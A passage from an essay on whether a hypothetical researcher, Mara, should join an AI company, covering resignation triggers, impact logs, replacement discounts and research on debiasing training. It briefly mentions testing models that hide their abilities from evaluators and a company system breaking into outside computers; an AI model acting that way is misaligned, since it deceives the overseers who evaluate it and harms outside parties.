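The third objection is philosophical. Suppose the event happens, but Mara has since learned a great deal about the company and now believes she should stay. It seems foolish for her to resign because of a sentence she wrote when she knew less.

The philosopher Richard Holton offers a partial answer in *Rational Resolve* (2004) and his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009). On his account, a resolution is an intention that people form partly to withstand desires they expect to have later. Temptation often changes what people think is best as well as what they want, so a tempted person may sincerely judge that this is a good time to make an exception. If she reconsiders her resolution, she will probably give in, so it can be rational to have a habit of not reconsidering. Holton defines weakness of will as giving up a resolution too readily.

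He thinks it is reasonable to reconsider a resolution when circumstances have changed so that it no longer serves its purpose. Suppose Mara resolved to leave if the company dropped a particular test, and it then did because outside researchers had shown that a new test catches everything the old one did. Her purpose was to avoid helping to release untested models, and leaving wouldn't serve it. But if she wants to stay because she likes her team and her next shares vest in May, she is facing the temptation she made the resolution to guard against.

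Holton's answer suits short temptations better than long ones. Someone who has resolved not to drink at a party can refuse a glass without reopening the question. Resigning takes weeks of conversations with managers, friends and perhaps a partner, who will all ask Mara why, so she can hardly avoid reconsidering. She also has to decide whether her new reason reflects a real change in circumstances or a temptation, and the salary could bias that judgment too.

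A mandatory review can avoid this problem. When the event happens, Mara doesn't have to resign, but she has to reconsider the whole decision with someone else by a fixed date. Whether this is better than leaving automatically depends on how good the condition and the reviewers are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving would be right in 70 of every 100 cases in which her condition is met. Leaving automatically would then be wrong in 30 of them. If Mara reviewed the decision alone and talked herself into staying 80 percent of the time, regardless of the facts, she would wrongly stay in 56 cases and wrongly leave in 6, for a total of 62 errors. Reviewers who reached the right answer 80 percent of the time would make 20 errors.

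If leaving wrongly and staying wrongly are equally bad, a review is better than an automatic exit only when the reviewers would be right more often than the automatic rule. So Mara should reserve automatic exit for events that would almost certainly mean she should go, and use reviews for the rest. After a review, she should stay only if the reviewers agree within 30 days that she should.

Her list might look like this:

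| Event | Who judges | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The company knowingly gives a regulator a false test result | Dr Lindqvist, from official findings | Resignation within 30 days |
| The company deletes a safety promise from the policy Mara saved | Dr Lindqvist, from the published text | Review within 30 days |
| A company system breaks into outside computers | Dr Lindqvist, from published reports | Review, or resignation if it is the second time in a year |
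| The company stops publishing what Dr Lindqvist needs to judge these events | Dr Lindqvist | Review within 30 days |
| Nothing on this list happens | Mara's advisers, every March and September | They consider the worst event so far and her record of what her work has changed |

Mara can now say what "wrong" means, so by the terms of her memo she should raise her 50 percent estimate. She shouldn't raise it much, because the executives who wrote their own rules mostly carried on. She would have better grounds for confidence if an experienced outsider had corrected her list and she had sent it to Dr Lindqvist before signing the contract.

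## Keeping a record of what one's work actually changed

If Mara joins, her advisers will look every March and September at a record of what her work has changed. Many people who fear AI but build it anyway say they make a difference from the inside. This is hard to check afterwards because nobody sees what would have happened without them. Suppose Mara argues for a new safety test in January and the company adopts it in August. She can remember arguing for it, but she can only guess whether the company would have adopted it if she had worked elsewhere, and she would like to think it wouldn't have.

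An impact log is a record of what Mara expects a piece of work to change, written before she starts it. Someone else can later compare it with what happened. She still won't see what would have happened without her work, but she can't revise her expectations afterward to suit the result.

### How people remember their results

*The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (Zimmermann, 2020) studied how people's beliefs change after feedback on a test of cognitive ability. Good news had a lasting effect, but the effect of bad news faded, and a month later people who had received bad news remembered the feedback as more favourable than it was. Rewarding people for accurate beliefs reduced the bias, which suggests that they hadn't completely forgotten the bad news. Mara will have no such reward for remembering the test she failed to get adopted.

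Something similar happens at work. *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022) studied about 230 managers of food and drink shops, who each quarter received a table ranking them against one another and a bonus based on their rank. When asked to recall results they had received about two months earlier, the best performers were quite accurate, while the others made large errors, mostly in their own favour. Part of this difference may arise because someone at the top can't remember doing better than they did. But managers with flattering memories were also more likely to overrate how they would do next. Judged against their past results, 48 percent were too optimistic about the coming quarter and 21 percent too pessimistic, and experienced managers were no more realistic. Mara will mostly have impressions to remember, which are easier to distort in her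 own favour than the exact figures these managers received.

*Motivated Memory in Economics* (Amelio and Zimmermann, 2023) describes this research as still young, and people may not be protecting their self-image. The economist Conlon proposes that rehearsal could produce the same pattern. If Mara talks about the safety test at ten dinners and never mentions the proposal that failed, she may remember the test better because she has repeated it. A written log would help whichever explanation is right.

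Mara might also misremember what she had expected. Bernstein (2016) describes a study by Fischhoff and Beyth in which people judged the likelihood of various outcomes of President Nixon's upcoming trip to China and the Soviet Union. After the trip, the researchers asked them to recall their predictions, and the predictions they remembered were closer to what had happened than the ones they had made. People who had thought it unlikely that Nixon would meet Chairman Mao remembered having thought it likely.

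This is a form of hindsight bias, and the evidence for it is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to replicate a related 1975 experiment by Fischhoff. One, with 890 people, found an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, and the other two failed. Christensen-Szalanski (1991) combined earlier studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. Depending on the task, the bias might change the decisions of anywhere from no one to about a quarter of people. Mara therefore has a modest reason to write down her predictions, but doing so takes only a few minutes.

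Hindsight should make her more modest about the safety test, since she can't claim much credit for something that seems inevitable. But if she also helped make training faster, she might apply hindsight selectively, deciding that the speed-up was bound to come while remembering the test as her own achievement.

In an online discussion about jobs at OpenAI, one commenter described a friend who had worked there, searched their conscience, and concluded that they were doing good alignment work. The friend eventually quit, and a few months later was aghast at concerns they had previously dismissed. This story is second-hand, and the friend's later view isn't necessarily right, because people who leave a company can have motives for thinking badly of it. But if the friend had written down each concern and why they dismissed it, they could have checked later whether the reasons were bad.

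### What goes in the log

Before each significant piece of work, Mara writes four things:

1. What she expects to change, and by what date, in words that let someone else decide whether it happened.
2. How likely this is if she does the work.
3. How likely it is if she doesn't, and why.
4. Any harm she expects, described in the same way.

She should decide in advance what counts as significant, such as anything that takes more than two weeks, or she'll log only the projects she is proud of. She should also give figures, even when they feel arbitrary. The commenter whose friend left OpenAI thought an employer can get its staff to ask whether they are sure a project will never help safety, a test almost any project passes, when they should be asking how much it will help.

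Six months later, a colleague from another team decides whether the change happened. Before seeing Mara's figures, the colleague also estimates how likely the change would have been without her. This is better than letting Mara judge her own work, though it is not an independent audit, because the colleague may like her or own shares in the company.

Mara then has to read the log. Walters and Fernbach (2021), in *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence*, asked 411 American investors to recall their returns on the two investments that had affected their portfolios most, and then to look them up. They remembered average returns of 44 and 41 percent, but the actual averages were 40 and 34 percent. In a later experiment, 366 investors all had access to their records, but those who looked up their important trades were less overconfident and less inclined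 to trade often than those who relied on memory. This is some of the best evidence for keeping a log, although brokerage statements record facts and a third of Mara's log will be guesses.

### Three entries

In the first entry, Mara proposes testing every new model for signs that it hides its abilities from evaluators. She estimates a 60 percent chance that the company will adopt the test by September if she pushes for it, and a 15 percent chance if she doesn't. The company adopts the test in August.

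It would be natural to claim 85 percent of the credit, on the grounds that there was only a 15 percent chance without her. That is too much, because the adoption is itself evidence that the company was receptive. Imagine 100 companies like hers. If she pushes, 60 adopt the test, and 15 of those would have adopted it anyway. She made the difference in 45 of the 60, or 75 percent. (This assumes that her pushing never puts a company off.)

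The second entry concerns a plan to give outside evaluators two more weeks with each model. Mara writes a memo supporting it. Because two executives already support the plan, she thinks it has a 76 percent chance of approval without her memo and 80 percent with it. The company approves the plan. By the same reasoning, there is a 5 percent chance (4 in 80) that her memo made the difference, but a year later she might well remember the extra time as her achievement.

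The third entry covers the work the company hired her for. She finds a way to train the next model in 40 fewer days. She had written that her colleagues would probably save 10 days without her, so she is responsible for 30. Since she thinks faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, she logs those 30 days as a harm.

### Counting the person who would have had the job

These figures compare Mara's work with an empty desk. If she had refused the job, someone else might have been sitting there. In her memo to Dr Lindqvist she put the chance that an equally able person would have taken it at 55 percent. If that person would have done everything she did, her effect survives only in the other 45 percent of cases, so she multiplies each figure by 0.45:

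| Work | Her effect compared with an empty desk | Her effect after counting a likely replacement |
|---|---|---|
| New safety test | 75% chance that she made the difference | 34% |
| Two more weeks for evaluators | 5% chance that she made the difference | 2% |
| Faster training | 30 days | 13.5 days |

The discount for what a replacement would have done has to apply to every row of the record. Someone who says both "they would have sped up training without me" and "they would never have had that test without me" is counting the replacement only when it makes their own work look better.

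The discount can't turn a harmful job into a good one if it is applied equally to good and harm. Suppose Mara thinks the safety test does as much good as 20 days of faster training does harm, and ignores the tiny second entry. Compared with leaving her job unfilled, she did 0.75 × 20 = 15 days' worth of good and 30 days of harm, a net harm of 15 days. Accounting for what a replacement would have done reduces the net harm to 6.75 days.

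To get a more favorable result, she has to claim that her replacement would have behaved differently. If he would have sped up training just as much but never pushed for the test, she can credit herself with all 15 days of good against 13.5 days of harm, a slightly positive balance. That result depends entirely on her earlier premise about being more careful, which she could check against what other people hired for similar jobs have pushed for. She should also consider that he might have been a worse engineer. If he would have saved only 30 days, her share of the harm rises to 19 days and the balance is negative again.

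That last possibility is one of 80,000 Hours' objections to the replaceability argument, and if talent is as scarce as 80,000 Hours suspects, 55 percent is too high. It also says in the guide that replaceability is usually too hard to model to count as an important factor. If Mara takes the job, for example, the runner-up goes somewhere else, perhaps to a rival or to the nonprofit she turned down, and anyone he displaces there has to go somewhere too.

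But leaving out replacement assumes that the chance of a replacement is zero, which is hard to believe of a job that pays $600,000. If Mara thinks the chance is between 30 and 80 percent, she should multiply her effects by a number between 0.7 and 0.2. Even a rough guess in that range is better than no adjustment. She can do this without letting replaceability decide whether to take the job, because the adjustment only estimates the size of her effect, and she needs other evidence to know whether that effect is good.

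80,000 Hours also quotes an anonymous adviser with a different reply. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds only a six-thousandth to the work on making AI more capable. The adviser thinks what this person learns and could later contribute to safety is probably worth more than that addition. 80,000 Hours is wary of such arguments because people can use them to justify unethical actions, but it doesn't rule them out.

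A six-thousandth of a very large harm can still be large. If a year of everyone's work raised the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people by one percentage point, each researcher's equal share would be about 13,000 expected deaths. The adviser's argument depends mostly on a separate claim, that faster progress now probably doesn't reduce safety much. Mara can log her later contribution as she would anything else, for example "By March 2029 I will have moved to safety work, 40 percent."

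### Scoring predictions and scoring impact

Forecasting tournaments give some reason to expect that a scored record would improve Mara's judgment. In the best-known one, which an American intelligence research agency began in 2011, thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events and were scored once the outcomes were known. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped lead, found that a short training course and working in groups made forecasters more accurate. Since all the forecasters were scored, this is weaker evidence about the effect of scoring alone. The shop managers also got a score every quarter and stayed overconfident.

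Mara's colleague can score her predictions in the same way. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1. Her 60 percent for the safety test scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, and her 80 percent for the evaluators scores 0.04. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

This score rewards her for predicting what the company will do, but it doesn't test her estimate of what would have happened without her. She could become excellent at forecasting company decisions and still be badly wrong about having caused them. If she had given the evaluators only a 10 percent chance of getting extra time without her memo, her score would still have been 0.04, but she would have claimed 88 percent of the credit instead of 5 percent.

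For small matters, Mara could run an experiment. If she has ten minor suggestions of about equal merit, she could pick five at random to argue for and only mention the rest. If the company adopts four of the first five and three of the others, her arguing may have achieved little, though ten suggestions are too few to prove much. She shouldn't decide at random whether to argue about a serious danger, so for larger matters she has to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a draft of the policy existed before her memo or whether a rival company adopted the same test within a year.

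Writing predictions down may not prevent hindsight bias. Rubin quotes Blank and colleagues (2026), who tested whether preregistration, in which scientists publish their predictions before a study, protects them against it. To their surprise, they found no support for the idea. Mara may still feel that she always expected the test to succeed, but she can check the log, where she wrote 60 percent.

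### Keeping the log confidential

A useful entry will often contain something secret, such as how the new training method works. 80,000 Hours says people fit these jobs better if they can follow tight security practices, and copying such entries to a laptop at home would go against those practices. Mara's contract may also treat her work notes as company property, so she should ask what she may keep before she signs it.

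Mara could store the full log on the company's systems, where the colleague who scores it can read it. If the company agrees, she could also keep a separate list with only the date, probabilities and result of each entry. Dr Lindqvist could then see that Mara gave the event in entry 7 a 60 percent chance and that it happened, without learning what the event was.

This arrangement has drawbacks. Mara may write less frankly about harms if her manager or a company lawyer might read the entry. She would also lose the full log when she left the company, which is when OpenAI's former employee might have most wanted one. And her advisers can't judge from a column of percentages whether her work did any good. For their reviews, she will need entries she can lawfully describe in general terms, such as "I shortened training by 40 days", without describing the method. If the company won't allow even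 that, her advisers should treat her account of her influence as unverified, however sincerely she gives it.

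## Does training against bias carry over to real decisions?

The checks so far take effort every time Mara uses them. She might prefer to take a course in avoiding bias, then rely on what she learned when an offer arrives. What she learned would have to last until then and carry over to a decision unlike any in the course, which psychologists call transfer. Training often improves people's answers to problems like the ones they practised, and some of the improvement lasts for two or three months, but there is very little evidence of transfer.

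### Early doubts about training

In 1982 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reviewed attempts to train people out of their biases and found little reason for optimism. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) calls this period a "rocky start" for training. Fischhoff described four methods: warning people about a bias, telling them which way it pushes their judgments, giving them feedback, and coaching them at length.

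Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, write that early training often helped people with one kind of problem but not with unfamiliar ones. It did carry over when the training was long, such as a statistics course, or when people knew they were being tested. Critics such as Daniel Kahneman concluded that trained people can correct a bias when something reminds them of it, but that they get no such reminders in ordinary life.

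Professional expertise has similar limits. Morewedge and colleagues cite research in which weather forecasters judged the chance of rain well but were overconfident about general knowledge. Describing a treatment by its survival rate rather than its death rate swayed doctors as easily as it swayed patients. So Mara's skill at finding errors in machine-learning experiments may not help her find errors in her reasons for taking a job.

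### An hour with a detective game

Morewedge and colleagues tested two short forms of training for an American intelligence research agency. In their first experiment, 243 people either watched a 30-minute video about three biases or played a detective game for about an hour. The biases were the bias blind spot, attributing people's behaviour too much to their character, and confirmation bias (looking for and favouring evidence that fits what one already believes). Players searched for a missing neighbour, and after each level they saw how biased their decisions had been and got practice problems. A second experiment used a different game and video, about three other biases.

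Participants answered questions designed to reveal the biases before the training, immediately after it, and again online two or three months later. Their bias scores fell by these amounts:

| Training | Immediately | At the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% after 8 weeks |
| First video | 19% | 20% after 8 weeks |
| Second game | 32% | 24% after 12 weeks |
| Second video | 26% | 19% after 12 weeks |

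Immediately afterwards, people who had watched the videos were better at recognising and naming the biases than people who had played the games, but the games generally reduced bias more. So Mara could learn to define confirmation bias perfectly without getting much better at avoiding it.

The experiments had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering similar questions several times. A later experiment by Rhodes and colleagues included a group who watched a video unrelated to bias. Their scores had also improved after eight weeks, but by less than those of people who played the games. Practice at the test therefore explains part of the improvement but probably not all of it.

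The first game taught people to avoid three forms of confirmation bias, and the test also covered three others. After two months, players had improved at least as much on the forms they hadn't practised as on those they had. Morewedge and colleagues take this as a sign that the training carried over to other forms of bias. But the players were answering questions in a bias test, given by researchers who had trained them to avoid bias. Some of those researchers had also helped design the game, although independent analysts checked the results.

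### What later reviews found

Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, looked for studies that measured bias at least two weeks after training. They found only 12 articles, and 11 of those tested similar games and videos. None followed people for more than about three months, but Korteling and colleagues think a useful test should last at least a year. Only one article measured transfer to a realistic decision in a different setting.

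In another of the 12, Aczel and colleagues asked people four weeks after training whether they remembered deciding anything differently because of it. Of those who had practised spotting the same statistical mistake in different situations, 58 percent said yes, compared with 32 percent of those who had only learned about the mistakes. This is encouraging if people remember accurately, but people who have recently taken a course have a reason to think it was useful.

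A much larger, later review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), covered 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. Trained students scored an average of 0.26 standard deviations higher than students in control groups. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical trained student would do better than about 60 percent of untrained ones. But every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in how it was run or reported could have distorted the result. The review does not establish whether the training improves students' decisions outside the classroom.

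Two of the reviewers add in *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?* that confirmation bias hardly changed, while overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback. This is bad news for Mara, because confirmation bias is the trained bias closest to her problem. The finding also seems to conflict with the large reductions that Morewedge and colleagues reported, possibly because they compared people with their own earlier scores, while the review compared trained students with others who had no such training.

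A study of professionals has the same difficulty. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested analysts who assess dangers such as floods and terrorism for a European government, and students of risk policy, before and after about 40 minutes of training. Both groups showed less confirmation bias afterwards, and the analysts improved about as much as the students, which suggests that experienced people can still benefit. But only 56 analysts completed both tests, the tests were on the same day, and no control group took them without the training.

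A longer course might have more lasting effects than an hour-long game. Florida State University reported a field experiment by the philosopher Michael Bishop in which a critical thinking course reduced four common biases for years. But students who reason better about biases in general may still make an exception for a job they want.

### The racing team

Korteling and colleagues' review includes only one article on transfer, a 2019 study by Sellier and colleagues. They offered the detective game to graduate business students at HEC Paris, who signed up for sessions held over 20 days. In a separate course, each student then did an unannounced exercise as the leader of a motor-racing team. Racing would probably earn the team a lot of money, but the car's engine might fail. Withdrawing would certainly be expensive.

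The exercise was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, but students had to decide whether to race or withdraw. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, with no apparent pattern. Only students who compared it with a second graph, of races without failures, could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold and that they should withdraw. Students who wanted to race could easily stop at the first graph and miss this.

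Some students took the exercise after playing the training game and others before. Of the 182 trained students, 58.8 percent chose to race, which was the worse answer, compared with 72.2 percent of the 108 untrained students. If the groups were otherwise alike, training led about 13 more students in every 100 to choose correctly. Sellier and colleagues originally wrote that trained students were 29 percent less likely to choose the worse answer. The journal's current abstract for *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gives the figure as 19 percent, which matches the two rates because the 13.4-point difference is about 19 percent of 72.2. Korteling and colleagues misread the 19 percent as the share of students who benefited.

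The students chose their own sessions, so those who played the game before the exercise may have been more conscientious than those who played it afterwards. They did score higher on a short test of reflective thinking, though the game might have caused that. The two groups' decisions still differed after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for these scores, grades and several other characteristics. The difference was larger among the 94 students who played within three days before or after the exercise, and these students should have been more alike. But the published models don't adjust for degree programme, and each of the three programmes did the exercise in its own class.

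The size of the effect is also uncertain, because with this many students the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 24 percentage points. Sellier and colleagues found no reliable sign that the effect faded, but only 57 students had trained more than six weeks earlier. Of these, 63 percent chose to race, but the group is too small to show with any confidence whether they differed from the untrained students.

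Even if the effect is real, the training might only have made students more cautious. Trained students were less confident in their answers, and the cautious answer in this exercise, withdrawing from the race, was the right one. Sellier and colleagues found that confidence didn't explain the result, but someone can be confident and still dislike risk. A second exercise in which the team should race would have shown whether the training improved judgment or only made students more willing to withdraw.

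In their written reasons, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average instead of 2.07), but not reliably more arguments against it. The training may have made them less likely to collect support for their first idea without making them better at looking for reasons against it. Sellier and colleagues acknowledge that the students may instead have chosen first and then written arguments to match.

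### How Mara's choice differs

The most important difference is probably that Mara wants a particular answer, while the students gained nothing by racing. Many of them presumably went wrong because the second graph didn't seem worth studying, and training can correct that habit. Mara might overlook evidence for the same reason, but she might also avoid it because it could cost her $1.6 million. A person who doesn't want to find something can use a good search method badly. The researchers who couldn't reduce working lawyers' bias about their own cases suspected a similar problem.

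Nobody knows whether Mara should join, which makes it easier for her to explain away a result she dislikes. Training may still help, because some of the questions her decision depends on do have answers. The game teaches players to test a rule of the form "if P, then Q" by looking for cases of P without Q. Mara's rule is that if a candidate refuses a job, someone equally able takes it. She should test this by looking for refusals after which nobody took the job. Meeting employees who had been second choices would teach her little, since such people could exist even if most refusals left a job unfilled.

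Players also learn from the game to find a cause by changing one thing at a time. If a cake made with honey, margarine and brown flour turns out well, they can test whether the honey was responsible by replacing it with sugar and keeping the other ingredients. The lower-pay test likewise changes only the salary. A trained person might think of this test unprompted, though they couldn't observe the result as they could with a cake.

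Mara will make this decision only once, but that shouldn't weaken the effect of training much. The business students also faced the racing exercise only once, without practice on similar cases or feedback before they chose. The lack of feedback is more of a problem after the decision. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?* says that people get feedback on their career choices roughly 20 years too late. If the training didn't help Mara, she would have no way of noticing, and she might trust her judgment more than before the course.

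Mara has one advantage over the students because she already suspects that she is rationalizing. They did not know that the exercise had anything to do with bias, so they had to recognise for themselves that the lesson applied. Kahneman's objection concerned people who get no reminder, and Mara can give herself one by writing "look for refusals after which nobody came" at the top of the page where she writes her reasons.

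### Changing the setting instead

If reminders matter that much, it may be easier to change how Mara decides than to change how she thinks. Morewedge and colleagues give an example of an aid that needs no training. Replacing a car that does 16 miles per gallon with one that does 20 saves 1.25 gallons over 100 miles, while going from 34 to 50 saves about 0.9. Most people assume the second change saves more, but they make this mistake much less often when they see fuel use in gallons per 100 miles. Mara's memo worked similarly by putting her four probabilities on one page, where Dr Lindqvist could multiply them.

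Other changes act on behaviour directly. In one study that Morewedge and colleagues cite, university employees were 36 percent more likely to get a flu vaccination if they were given an appointment they could cancel than if they had to make one themselves. In another, employees saved much more for retirement when they committed part of their future pay rises in advance. Mara would use the same principle if she gave up her equity before it vested.

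Unlike with training, someone has to set up these methods for each decision. An appointment for a vaccination doesn't help with the employee's next choice. The designer also has to know which option is better. Doctors can recommend vaccination, but nobody can safely make "refuse" the default answer to every offer from an AI company.

Procedures that control when people see information avoid this last problem. Advisors in Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's game gave better advice when they judged first, although nobody told them which product to recommend. Mara already knows the salary, so she can't judge the company without that knowledge, but she can still choose her own readers, dates and defaults. These don't depend on her remembering a lesson at the right moment, so she should arrange them before training and treat training as an extra.

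### An experiment on real job offers

No published study appears to test bias training on people choosing between real jobs, or on the staff of AI companies. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?* reports that its reviewers are now applying their findings to high school students' career decisions, but they haven't announced any results.

Researchers could run such a study with students finishing machine-learning degrees who don't yet have a job offer. A university careers office would give a random half of them an hour or two of training against bias and the other half a CV-writing session. Some weeks later, a different department would survey everyone who had at least two offers. It would ask a random half of each group to follow a procedure before choosing, such as listing reasons against their preferred job and sending the list to someone with no stake in the decision. The study would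 show the effects of the training and the procedure, separately and together.

Nobody could score the choices themselves, so participants would estimate the probability of events at both employers that an outsider could check within a year. They might predict whether a job they turn down will be filled within three months, whether the employer will weaken a published safety rule, or whether new staff will spend most of their time on the work described in the job advertisement.

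The main measure would be how much more people overrate the better-paying employer than the other one. Suppose untrained people give favourable events an average probability of 70 percent at the better-paying employer and 55 percent at the other, and half of the events happen at each. Their estimates are 20 points too high for the better-paying employer and 5 points too high for the other, a gap of 15. If training lowers both estimates by 5 points, people are less optimistic overall but the gap is still 15. If it lowers only the estimate for the better-paying employer, to 60 percent, the gap falls to 5. Researchers should also record who accepts which job, but they shouldn't count acceptances as failures.

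The study would need about 230 people with training and 230 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, the average in Swaryandini and colleagues' review. If the effect were half as large for people with money at stake, the study would need about 930 in each group. Researchers would struggle to find that many people with offers from frontier AI companies, so they would probably have to start with graduates choosing between ordinary employers. Those graduates would have a salary at stake, but they wouldn't be deciding whether to build something they think could cause a catastrophe.
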